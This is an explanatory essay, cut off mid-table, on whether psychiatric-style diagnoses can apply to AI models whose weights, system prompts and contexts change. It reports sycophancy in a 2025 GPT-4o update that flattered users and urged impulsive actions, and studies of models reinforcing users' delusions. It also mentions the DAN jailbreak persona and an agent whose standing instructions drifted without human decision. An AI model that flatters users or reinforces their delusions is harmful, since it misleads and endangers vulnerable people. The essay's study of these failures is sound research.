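# Whether AI systems can be given psychiatric-style diagnoses when training and interaction keep changing their behaviour

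## What a diagnosis claims and how AI systems change

A psychiatric diagnosis assigns a person to a diagnostic category, which is a named condition with stated criteria. In the past few years, researchers and clinicians have begun to use such categories for AI systems, above all for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have called models anxious, depressed, addicted and helpless, given them clinical questionnaires, and published lists of AI disorders modelled on psychiatric manuals. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) audited 43 published studies that either described a machine in psychiatric language or tried to induce a psychiatric state in one. A description of a model's behaviour can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the model is conscious or can suffer.

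A clinician who diagnoses depression expects to find it again the next week. That expectation is much less safe with a language model. Suppose someone tests a chatbot on Monday and calls it anxious, or sycophantic (prone to flattering users and agreeing with them). By Friday, the developer may have replaced the model's weights, the numbers that are set by training and stay fixed during use, or kept the weights and rewritten the instructions. Even if nothing in the system has changed, a different person may be using it. It is therefore unclear what Monday's diagnosis was about.

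Most of this has happened to a real product within a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business places before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An assessor who opened ChatGPT on Saturday, early on Monday and again on Wednesday would have encountered the new weights, then the new weights with corrective instructions, then an older set of weights, all under the name GPT-4o.

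Anxiety can come and go even faster. Schulz and Scheuber describe a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a twenty-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. Given only the questionnaire, the model scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. With its weights unchanged, it scored in the high range when a story about a car accident or a military ambush came first, and a relaxation text placed after the story brought the score part of the way back down.

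### What a clinician claims in making a diagnosis

A clinician who makes a diagnosis claims that the patient's symptoms belong together, that they will follow a roughly known course, that the condition differs from similar ones, and that naming it helps in choosing a treatment. The psychiatrists Goodwin and Guze emphasised the course most, writing that "Diagnosis is prognosis" (quoted in Kendell and Jablensky, 2003, *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*).

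Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, turned these claims into a five-phase research programme. Clinical description covers the symptoms, the kind of people who have them and what tends to set them off. Laboratory study includes psychological tests, radiology and post-mortem findings. Researchers then exclude other disorders, follow the same patients over time, and look for the condition among their relatives. Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia and concluded from follow-up and family studies that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Kendler later added response to treatment and the consistency of the diagnosis over time to these kinds of evidence, which psychiatrists call validators.

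Several validators can be applied to a language model fairly easily. An assessor can describe the behaviour, run tests, rule out other explanations and see whether a remedy works. Family studies have a loose counterpart in comparisons of models that share a common ancestor. Follow-up is harder to apply because it assumes that the assessor can find the same patient again.

There is disagreement about what the validators are supposed to establish. A category is valid if it picks out a real condition rather than an accident of measurement. It has utility if it helps to predict what happens next or to choose a remedy, and it can have utility without being valid. Kendell and Jablensky complained that psychiatrists confused validity with utility. Their example was Robert Spitzer, the principal architect of the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual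 of Mental Disorders* (DSM), who had written of "clinical utility (validity)" as though the words were interchangeable.

Their strict test for validity depends on what defines the category. If a set of symptoms defines it, it must have a "zone of rarity" around it, with few cases falling between it and neighbouring conditions or between it and health. If something deeper defines it, that feature must be clearly different from what lies behind similar-looking conditions. Down's syndrome passes because an extra chromosome 21 defines it and partial cases are uncommon. Schizophrenia and most other psychiatric diagnoses had not passed in 2003, largely because nobody had done the right studies. Jablensky reached the same conclusion in *Psychiatric classifications* (2016).

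One objection is that this bar is too high, since many accepted medical diagnoses would struggle to meet it. Kendell and Jablensky concede that high blood pressure shades into normal blood pressure with no visible gap, and that doctors draw the line where it is practical. But they do not want to discard the diagnoses that fail. In their view, validity is all or nothing and does not depend on context, while utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using the label and for what. Bipolar disorder is a very useful concept on an acute ward, where staff must decide who needs long-term medication, and less useful in a rehabilitation programme. They also warn of reification, saying that once a label has entered an official list with a precise definition, people start to treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms.

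"Sycophantic" may well be a useful but unproven label. It clearly helps a company decide whether to withdraw an update, even if nobody has shown a gap between sycophantic models and merely agreeable ones. Researchers would need to show that gap before calling sycophancy a distinct disorder.

### Agreement between raters

A diagnosis can have little validity or utility without reliability, which is the extent to which repeated or independent assessments of the same case agree. If clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, patients given the label are unlikely to share a cause or a response to treatment. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) therefore holds that a diagnosis cannot be valid unless it is reliable. But reliability does not guarantee validity, since doctors can agree perfectly about who has a fever without having identified a disease.

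Percentage agreement is a poor measure of reliability. The University of York teaching notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* give the example of an observer who answers "no" to every case. A colleague who says "no" to 80 cases out of 100 will agree with this observer 80% of the time, although the observer might as well have been asleep. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

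κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose two raters each label 10 of the same 100 chatbot transcripts disordered, and their labels match on 90. By chance, both would say "disordered" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases and "not disordered" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Although the raters agree on 90% of transcripts, only five were labelled disordered by both, so each rater confirmed only half of the other's diagnoses.

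Kappa also falls when a condition is rare. If two raters each judge any given case correctly 95% of the time, the formula in the York notes gives a kappa of 0.81 when half of the cases have the condition, 0.61 when a tenth do, and 0.14 when one in a hundred does. Accurate raters can therefore get a low kappa when they study a model that misbehaves only occasionally, and a kappa is hard to interpret without the prevalence. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (2020) reports 90% agreement on major depression and a kappa of 0.77. This is well above the 0.44 in the worked example because about a third of the participants met the criteria.

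For the fifth edition of the DSM, Regier and colleagues measured agreement at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, neither knowing of any earlier diagnosis. They used their ordinary style of interview and then a computerised checklist of the criteria. The statistic was the intraclass kappa, a close relative of Cohen's. These are results for adults:

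| Disorder | Kappa, sites pooled | 95% interval | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.13, 0.42 |
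| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | one site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | −0.04, 0.19 |

Regier and colleagues call a kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Landis and Koch had earlier called nearly the same range "moderate", so the numbers deserve more attention than the adjectives.

Clinicians agree poorly on depression in these trials partly because patients with depression vary so much and often have other disorders too. If one clinician records depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress, and the other attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress, they agree on that diagnosis but not on the other three. Kappa for depression was 0.28 in these trials and 0.77 in the computer-assisted interview, which also suggests that it depends on the procedure and the group of patients as much as on the disorder. An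 AI category with a kappa of 0.3 would be about as reliable as a diagnosis of major depression in ordinary clinics, which is a low standard but the one psychiatry meets in practice.

### How often human diagnoses change

People's diagnoses also change. *Diagnostic Stability of ICD/DSM First Episode Psychosis Diagnoses* (Fusar-Poli, Cappucciati and colleagues, 2016) pooled 42 studies of 14,484 people with a first episode of psychosis, followed for an average of 4.5 years. Of those first diagnosed with schizophrenia, 90% kept that diagnosis, compared with 72% for schizoaffective disorder, 59% for delusional disorder and 29% for schizophreniform disorder, a DSM label for schizophrenia-like episodes that have lasted less than six months. About 57% of the schizophreniform group were later diagnosed with schizophrenia, which is roughly what one would expect when the label is given before anyone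 knows how long the illness will last. The stability figures are slightly inflated because patients who had recovered by follow-up were counted as keeping their original diagnosis.

*Long-term diagnostic and social outcomes after first psychiatric hospitalization* (Nordgaard, Saebye and colleagues, 2026) followed 150 Danish patients for 20 years after their first psychiatric admission. The probability of receiving the same diagnosis again was 81.6% for schizophrenia and 53.3% for depression. Patients with a personality disorder were no more likely than the others to receive that diagnosis later, even though the manuals define personality disorders as enduring. Some of the apparent stability may come from clinicians deferring to a colleague's first impression. A changed diagnosis does not necessarily mean the first was wrong, because new symptoms can appear and old ones can become clearer.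 Diagnoses seem more stable in teenagers. *Diagnostic variability of mental disorders in adolescence* (2026) covered 770 young people in nine countries, and about 80% to 100% kept their diagnosis, depending on the disorder.

So it would be unfair to demand that a diagnosis of an AI model never change. But in all of these studies, researchers could assume that they were following up the same person they had first assessed. Nordgaard and colleagues matched patients to the national registers by personal identification number and left out the one patient whose number was missing. A product name such as GPT-4o does not establish that the model at follow-up is the one first assessed.

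### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Write w for the weights and c for the context, meaning all the text the model can read when it replies, including instructions, earlier turns and stored notes. The probability of a reply made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is then

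P(x₁, …, xₙ | w, c) = p(x₁ | w, c) × p(x₂ | w, c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | w, c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Unless an experimenter alters the model's internal computation while it runs, a change in behaviour has to come from the weights w, the context c or random sampling.

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across a large part of all the text people have ever published. As Schulz and Scheuber point out, that text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports of illness. A model can therefore predict fairly well how an anxious person would fill in an anxiety scale before anyone gives the model one. Pretraining is slow and expensive, so developers typically repeat it only for a new generation of models.

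Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, changing its weights again. OpenAI describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The mix of signals strongly affects how the model behaves. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

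Post-training happens often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training and all under the same name. Frequent updates have continued with later models. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default on 5 May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a change to its response style on 28 May, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here* reports another new version after that. Paying users could meanwhile keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, so two people who both said they were talking to ChatGPT might have been using different models. In August 2026 OpenAI also revised the standard for good behaviour itself, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models are supposed to behave.

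A developer can rewrite a system prompt overnight without retraining the model, as OpenAI did that Sunday. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the wording from before and after the fix. The earlier version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of the conversation. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, said at the time that the launch system message had unintended effects on the model's behaviour. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI blamed training. Both explanations can be true, but a problem diagnosed in the instructions needs a different repair from one diagnosed in the weights. Businesses that build products on a model also write system prompts, so one set of weights may be running under many sets of instructions at once.

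The user mostly controls the rest of the context, which changes with every message. Stored notes from earlier chats can add to it. OpenAI found cases in which such memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Context can also outlast the weights that helped produce it. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that their earlier conversations can carry over to newer models, though tone or style may shift, so a new model may continue a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. Psychiatry's nearest precedent is the drug-induced state. The manuals distinguish a substance-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether it persists after intoxication and withdrawal. Schulz and Scheuber adapt this rule to models by checking whether a change persists in a new conversation with nothing carried over.

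The remaining source of change is the random draw that selects each token. Two identical copies of a model can answer the same question differently, so a single alarming reply is weak evidence, and assessors have to compare rates over repeated runs. This randomness also makes agreement between raters harder to measure. In some earlier DSM trials, two clinicians rated the same interview, sometimes from videotape, whereas in the DSM-5 trials each clinician held a separate interview. Raters of a chatbot can likewise read the same transcript or hold separate conversations. If they read the same transcript, they can differ only in judgement, but if they hold separate conversations, they may also differ because the model gave them different answers. A kappa from separate conversations is the one to compare with the DSM-5 figures.

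## Deciding what is being diagnosed: the weights, the instructions or the conversation

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt and then its weights, so it was treating two different things. Anyone who had diagnosed the model as sycophantic at the time should have been able to name the object of diagnosis by saying whether the prompt or the weights were at fault.

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a proposal for writing clinical case reports about AI models, explains why this matters with an example of two models that invent facts. One learned errors from its training data, while the other has a system prompt that pushes it to answer even when it has no grounds to. A better prompt will fix only the second model.

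A diagnosis of the weights is the broadest of the three claims. It implies that the behaviour will appear in new conversations, with different users and in every product that uses the same version of the model, and that it will persist until someone retrains the model. A single exception does not refute the diagnosis, just as a person whose tablets control their blood pressure still has high blood pressure. But tests with only one system prompt provide very little support for it.

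Most people who complain about a chatbot are complaining about a product, which consists of the weights, a system prompt, tools such as web search, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps stored notes about the user. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, distinguish the model from two systems that a company builds on it. Software developers use one through an API, which lets their programs send text to the model, usually with few additions from the company. The public uses the other through an app or website, where the company can add more filters and instructions. Steel and colleagues want Canadian law to regulate the app because that is what users encounter. A diagnosis of the app stops being valid whenever the company changes any part of it, and outsiders often cannot see these changes.

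A diagnosis can also apply to a single conversation. The transcript then contains nearly all the evidence, lacking only hidden instructions and stored notes. One such diagnosis might be that the model has started to endorse a user's delusion and will probably keep doing so for the rest of the exchange. That may be all a worried relative or a safety team needs to know, but it gives little reason to expect the same behaviour in the next conversation.

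A persona does not belong to any one set of weights. It is a character with a recognisable voice and attitudes, and several models can adopt the same one if they all learned from text about it. Schulz and Scheuber mention DAN, a character that users invented to get models to drop their safety rules. When researchers rewarded one model for giving incorrect advice, it named characters such as DAN more often in its written reasoning. An assessor can check whether a character could account for a behaviour by telling an unmodified copy of the model to play it and seeing if the behaviour appears. A diagnosis of the persona would still describe only what the model does in character, not how often it adopts that character.

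### The developer interface and the app

Researchers mostly test models through the API, which is cheaper and lets them control the settings. If the app behaved the same way, they could diagnose it without testing it directly. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent the same prompts to the API and the app within seconds of each other, using fresh chats with memory off, and repeated this five times. Across nine standard tests, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

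The gap was much larger on the test most relevant to sycophancy. Each test item pairs a post about a moral dispute with a rewritten version in which right and wrong are swapped. A model that sides with the poster both times is agreeing with whoever is speaking. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API, and Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode scored 19 points worse. Someone who cleared Haiku of sycophancy based on its API results would not have been describing the behaviour that app users encounter.

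Wang and colleagues tested whether the app's system prompt explained the gap by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' prompts to their API requests for five of the models. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4, though the circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference on the two tests where they tried it. They could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same weights.

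In the audit by Steel and colleagues, ChatGPT's app looked safer than its API. But they had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly gave them the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. They could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the different models explained the result.

Whether the app or the API produced more harmful behaviour varied between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed. Kirgis and colleagues also tested one API endpoint (the address to which a developer's software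 sends its requests) twice, two months apart, and got opposite results. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, though the main findings were the same whichever grader's scores they used. OpenAI's documentation presents these endpoints as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so an assessor had good reason to trust them.

A much larger comparison found that the apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners that offer resources to the user. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), from the AI evaluation group Transluce, reports on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their APIs differ from their apps. There could still be large gaps between the app and the API for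 individual models, so someone diagnosing one product needs evidence about that product.

Sometimes outside assessors can no longer examine the product people used. By August 2026 the companies had withdrawn GPT-4o and other older models from their apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, against roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. These figures are good evidence about the old models as developers can still reach them, but weaker evidence about the apps people were using in 2025.

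If a chatbot app has memory, its behaviour can also depend on the user. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) asked 15 volunteers to fill in 11 psychological questionnaires, then give the same questionnaires to the chatbots they used regularly. For every volunteer, the two sets of answers correlated across 40 scales, at between 0.44 and 0.88. They take this as a sign of partial alignment with the user. But people tend to score higher on some scales than on others, so two strangers' answers would probably correlate too. A better test would be whether each chatbot resembles its own user more than the other fourteen. If it does, the diagnosis applies to the chatbot on that person's account.

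### Comparing a model with its own copy

After choosing whether to diagnose the weights, the instructions or the conversation, the assessor has to show that something about it has changed, and why. Schulz and Scheuber call their standard for this the cause criterion. They wrote it for researchers who use AI models to study human illness, but it works just as well for someone studying the model itself.

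A doctor who suspects that a drug has changed a patient cannot see how the same patient would have been without it, so doctors rely on earlier records, timing and comparison groups. An assessor of a language model can make the comparison directly by copying the weights exactly, putting only one copy through the suspected cause and keeping everything else the same. Any stable difference between the copies must then come from what happened to that copy. Finding out which part of its history was responsible takes more copies, each with a different part left out.

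The difference also has to persist over repeated runs. Suppose the exposed copy flatters the user in 6 of 20 replies and the untouched copy in 2 of 20. If the two copies were equally prone to flattery, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. With 60 of 200 against 20 of 200, it would very rarely occur by chance.

Schulz and Scheuber also ask what kind of thing has changed. A model that endorses a user's wrong arithmetic may lack the ability to do the sum. Or it may have a disposition to endorse the wrong answer only when the user seems attached to it, and get the sum right when someone asks neutrally. The remedy and the blame differ between the two cases. A questionnaire score cannot distinguish them because it shows only that the answers changed.

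The last step is to start a new conversation with the same weights and nothing carried over. If the change disappears, it was an in-context state, like the high anxiety scores that Ben-Zion and colleagues got from GPT-4. If it persists, it must be in the weights, which makes it a lasting state. Schulz and Scheuber's example is a set of models that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed computer code. The distinction matters for any claim about treatment, because deleting the conversation would have lowered GPT-4's score more than the relaxation text did, and nothing in the model would have needed treating.

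The comparison with drug-induced illness goes back to amphetamine. In 1958 Connell described 42 patients whose psychosis under the drug was indistinguishable from paranoid schizophrenia. Experimenters later produced the same psychosis in volunteers with high doses, and it cleared within days of the last dose. A psychiatrist who saw one of those volunteers at the height of the episode could not have told the two conditions apart from the symptoms, but could have done so by waiting. With an AI system, starting a new conversation provides the same test in a second, and more cleanly, because none of the earlier text remains. Schulz and Scheuber do not treat in-context states as unreal. Amphetamine psychosis was also a real psychosis, but a diagnosis of schizophrenia would have led to the wrong prediction of its course.

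Memory files complicate this distinction. Some products write summaries of earlier conversations, or keep a file that the model reads at the start of every new one. Schulz and Scheuber treat such a file like any other text, so a proper fresh start excludes it and whatever it causes is an in-context state. That is correct about the weights, but the user never gets a fresh start without clearing the memory. If the file describes the user as a misunderstood genius, the model may flatter them in every conversation for a year. This is like a patient whose psychosis is caused by the amphetamine they take every morning. A doctor who told the family that the psychosis was temporary would be right in theory but wouldn't help them.

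An assessor should run the test twice, with the file and without it. If a behaviour persists with the file but disappears without it, it is specific to the account, and editing the file should remove it. This is harder with agents that write their own instructions. Jeong describes Hazel_OC, an agent on the social platform Moltbook whose standing instructions drifted in response to feedback from the platform, without a human deciding on the changes. An assessor who wiped those instructions would find nothing wrong with the weights, but would also have removed most of what people on Moltbook knew as Hazel_OC. The evidence comes from the agent's own reports, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show that it is common.

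Few studies meet the whole standard. Of the 43 that Schulz and Scheuber audited, 11 compared the model with an identical copy, established an ability or a disposition, and recorded whether the change lasted. Another 25 did part of this. Most of the studies had an identical copy for comparison but recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output. The remaining seven had no comparison. Someone assessing a released model often has none either, because the natural comparison is the version before the last round of training, and perhaps only the developer still has it.

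### How far instructions can move a model

Jeong's best-controlled experiment tested the effect of instructions while the weights stayed fixed. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which *M-CARE* calls the Trust Game. In each round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. Both got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. After every round there was an 85% chance of another, so a match lasted a little under seven rounds on average.

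In ten matches where the players had no special instructions, they cooperated about 95% of the time, and nine of the matches were draws. In ten other matches, one player was instructed "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other "Never lose, careful, methodical, solid defense". Cooperation fell to about 20%, although neither instruction mentioned defecting.

The drop is too large to put down to chance, but the 20% is hard to interpret because it pools two players who had different instructions and were reacting to each other. In another set of matches, Claude Sonnet, a more capable model from the same company, behaved differently depending on its opponent. It cooperated in every round against itself and against an uninstructed Haiku. When it played a Haiku with the aggressive instruction, both players cooperated in 46 rounds and both defected in 56, though according to Jeong, Sonnet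 never defected first. Nobody had changed Sonnet's weights or given it any instructions. An assessor who had watched only the matches against the aggressive Haiku might have called Sonnet hostile, even though the hostility began with Haiku's prompt.

Jeong then repeated the comparison in four other games and scored the influence of the instructions from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). The games included Avalon, in which a secret saboteur tries to wreck a series of quests, and Codenames, in which one player gives a clue meant to lead a partner to several words.

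| Game | What Jeong measured | Without instructions | With instructions | Raw difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | Cooperation rate | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Poker | Mix of actions, under three strategies | varies by action | varies by strategy | averaged | 0.65 |
| Avalon | Timing of first sabotage, as a fraction of five quests | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Codenames | Share of clues for three or more words | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
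| Chess | Share of games drawn | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Jeong proposes that instructions influence behaviour most when there are few possible moves, when the model has learned little about the game and when the instruction applies to the very next decision. "Be aggressive" has an obvious meaning for a player who can only cooperate or defect, but it doesn't indicate which of the 20 to 40 legal moves to choose in a chess position. The model also did not follow an instruction to avoid the Sicilian opening.

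This is plausible, but the index is poor evidence for it. Avalon, Codenames and chess have scores of 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10, but these come from a rescaling. The raw differences are almost the same, and chess has the largest of the three. Jeong warns that the index gives only a ranking, because each game has its own measure, and maintains that the ranking is robust, although these three games would be about level on the raw differences.

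One research group ran all the experiments, mostly on Claude models, and Jeong credits two Claude instances with helping to run and analyse them. Jeong reports that no outside group had replicated the result as of March 2026. The Trust Game would be easy to repeat, and an outside group could give both players the same instruction, which would make the 20% easier to interpret.

The weights made a difference when the models had no instructions. Two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, cooperated in every round of their ten matches, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated about 71% of the time. So both the model and the prompt affect cooperation, which raises the question of how much each contributes.

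### Dividing the variation between model and prompt

The following example is constructed. Model A has the two cooperation rates from Jeong's experiment, and model B is invented.

| | Neutral prompt | Competitive prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 30% | 57.5% |
| Average | 90% | 25% | 57.5% |

Statisticians split each rate into four parts:

rate = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the prompt + interaction

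The interaction is the effect of a particular pairing of model and prompt beyond their separate effects. Here the two models have the same average, so the effect of the model is zero. The prompt moves the rate 32.5 points up or down from the overall average of 57.5%. The prompt's effect alone would put model A at 90% under the neutral prompt, but its actual rate is 95%, so the interaction is 5 points. Each effect contributes to the variance in proportion to its square, which is about 1,056 for the prompt and 25 for the interaction. The prompt therefore accounts for 1,056 / 1,081, or about 98% of the variance, the interaction for about 2% and the model for none.

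Average scores don't distinguish model A from model B, but their scores under each prompt do. The competitive prompt lowers A's score by 75 points and B's by only 55, which a business choosing between them for a negotiating tool would want to know.

Detecting the profile takes a fair amount of testing. With ten independent decisions in each of the four cells, the standard error on that 20-point difference between the drops is about 23 points, so the assessor would have learned almost nothing. With a hundred decisions in each cell, it is about 7 points.

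The 98% depends on the prompts the assessor chose, so it isn't a general fact about language models. Suppose the assessor had replaced the competitive prompt with a mild one, under which A cooperates 93% of the time and B 83%, and kept the neutral results unchanged. The model would then account for 96% of the variance and the prompt for 4%. The same two models, previously indistinguishable on average, would now be clearly different. An estimate of how much of a behaviour is due to the model therefore can't be interpreted unless the assessor specifies which prompts it covers.

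In real results, too, most of the variance can come from the interaction between the model and the route used to reach it (API or app). On a test of social bias, Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but worse in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). The same calculation attributes about 85% of the variance to the interaction, 14% to the model and 1% to the route. These shares are rough, because the gaps are small and the test had only 200 questions. Still, the question of which model was less biased could not be answered here without specifying the route.

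### Whether the pattern can be the trait

Psychologists had this argument about people long before language models existed. Someone who is talkative at work may be silent at parties, and critics of personality research took such inconsistency as a sign that traits existed mostly in observers' perceptions. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda replied in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) that a person's behaviour can vary between situations in a stable pattern. Drawing on observations of children at a summer camp, they argued that two children may be equally aggressive overall, one mainly when other children approach and the other mainly when adults tell them off. If each child keeps to the same pattern week after week, the pattern is part of that child's personality. Mischel and Shoda described it as a set of if-then rules, each linking a situation to a behaviour.

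Psychiatry already uses diagnoses of this form. A person with a phobia of spiders may be calm in a room without one, and this doesn't refute the diagnosis. Similarly, "cooperates unless told to win" could be a reasonable description of model A. It predicts the model's behaviour and suggests a remedy, keeping competitive language out of the system prompt.

The argument needs more work for a language model. A child might have behaved differently the following week, so Mischel and Shoda learned something when the pattern held. With fixed weights and the same context, a model's answers can vary only through random sampling, so stability is expected. Fedorinina and colleagues gave their questionnaires to 22 models through APIs, three times at each randomness setting, and found that personality scores hardly changed while anxiety and depression scores changed most. They describe the models' profiles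 as coherent and relatively stable, but the prompt wording was the same each time, so the stable scores mainly show that random sampling had little effect on those answers.

A pattern would be a discovery if it extended to prompts nobody has tried yet, but the unlimited range of prompts is an obstacle to finding one. A child at camp meets a fairly small set of situations repeatedly, whereas a model may meet any text, including text that dictates the pattern. If a system prompt tells a model to be gentle with children and rude to adults, and the model complies, the if-then rule comes from whoever wrote the prompt. Including every possible prompt in the profile doesn't help, because a complete list of what a model does in every context is just a description of its weights. Each version has its own weights, so the list could never put two models in the same diagnostic category.

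The rescue therefore works only if the assessor describes prompts by their features, such as whether they reward winning, and then predicts behaviour under new prompts with those features. Jeong's results suggest that such predictions can fail. In an earlier simulation in which agents had to survive on limited resources, agents built on Mistral survived 95% of the time under one persona and 15% under another, while Haiku hardly responded to such changes, a condition Jeong called "Double Robustness". An assessor relying on that result would have expected a line of competitive advice to have little effect on Haiku in the Trust Game, but its cooperation fell by 75 points. Jeong's explanation is that Haiku resists instructions in complicated settings but follows them when there are only two choices. That may well be right, but it was proposed after the results were known, and testing it would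 require predicting the result of a sixth game before playing it.

A model's behaviour can depend even on the language of the conversation. Jeong reports that a Llama model behaved in categorically different ways in English and Korean, so a profile based on English prompts may not describe its behaviour in Korean.

A product is easier to diagnose in this way than a set of weights, because it is used in a narrower range of contexts. A company that runs a tutoring app knows its own system prompt and can draw a random sample of real conversations. "When a pupil insists on a wrong answer, this tutor gives way three times in ten" is an if-then diagnosis that another assessor could check on a new sample. A user who finds a bizarre prompt that makes the tutor give way every time has not refuted the diagnosis, because it describes how often the tutor gives way across real conversations.

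When thousands of businesses use the same weights through an API, the assessor has to state the range of prompts tested and limit any claims to that range. Outsiders have difficulty choosing a realistic range because AI companies hold the records of what people type. For conversations about mental health, Transluce addressed this problem by obtaining anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude. It used the information to make its 157 simulated users more realistic and published a dataset describing that use, which other assessors can draw on when choosing prompts.

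## Writing criteria for a disorder: the published classifications

An assessor who has decided whether to diagnose the weights, the instructions or the conversation then needs criteria for telling a disorder from ordinary behaviour. Psychiatric terms are already common in this field, and 31 of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited apply one to a machine. Such terms are of little use unless different assessors apply them to the same behaviour.

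In an earlier paper, *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, Ashrafian argued that an AI could become mentally ill only if it first had some degree of consciousness, sentience and rationality, which could then break down. The recent classifications start from behaviour instead. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) describes 32 dysfunctions. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) gives criteria for five syndromes, and in the same month Jeong published M-CARE, a format for case reports, with 20 cases. An online manual of AI disorders covers faults of reasoning in its *Chapter C*.

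### Where the categories came from

Watson and Hessami started with well-known failures such as hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts. They collected public reports of AI misbehaviour, grouped them by theme and arranged the groups on the pattern of human psychopathology. They preferred psychiatry to engineering fault trees because it already deals with lasting patterns of behaviour in a complex system and already links diagnosis to treatment. To get onto the list, a dysfunction had to be persistent, had to impair the system's function or its alignment with human goals, and had to have a plausible cause specific to AI. The 32 that qualified fall on seven axes:

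| Axis | What fails | Dysfunctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Knowing | 5 | Taking a fictional scenario for fact |
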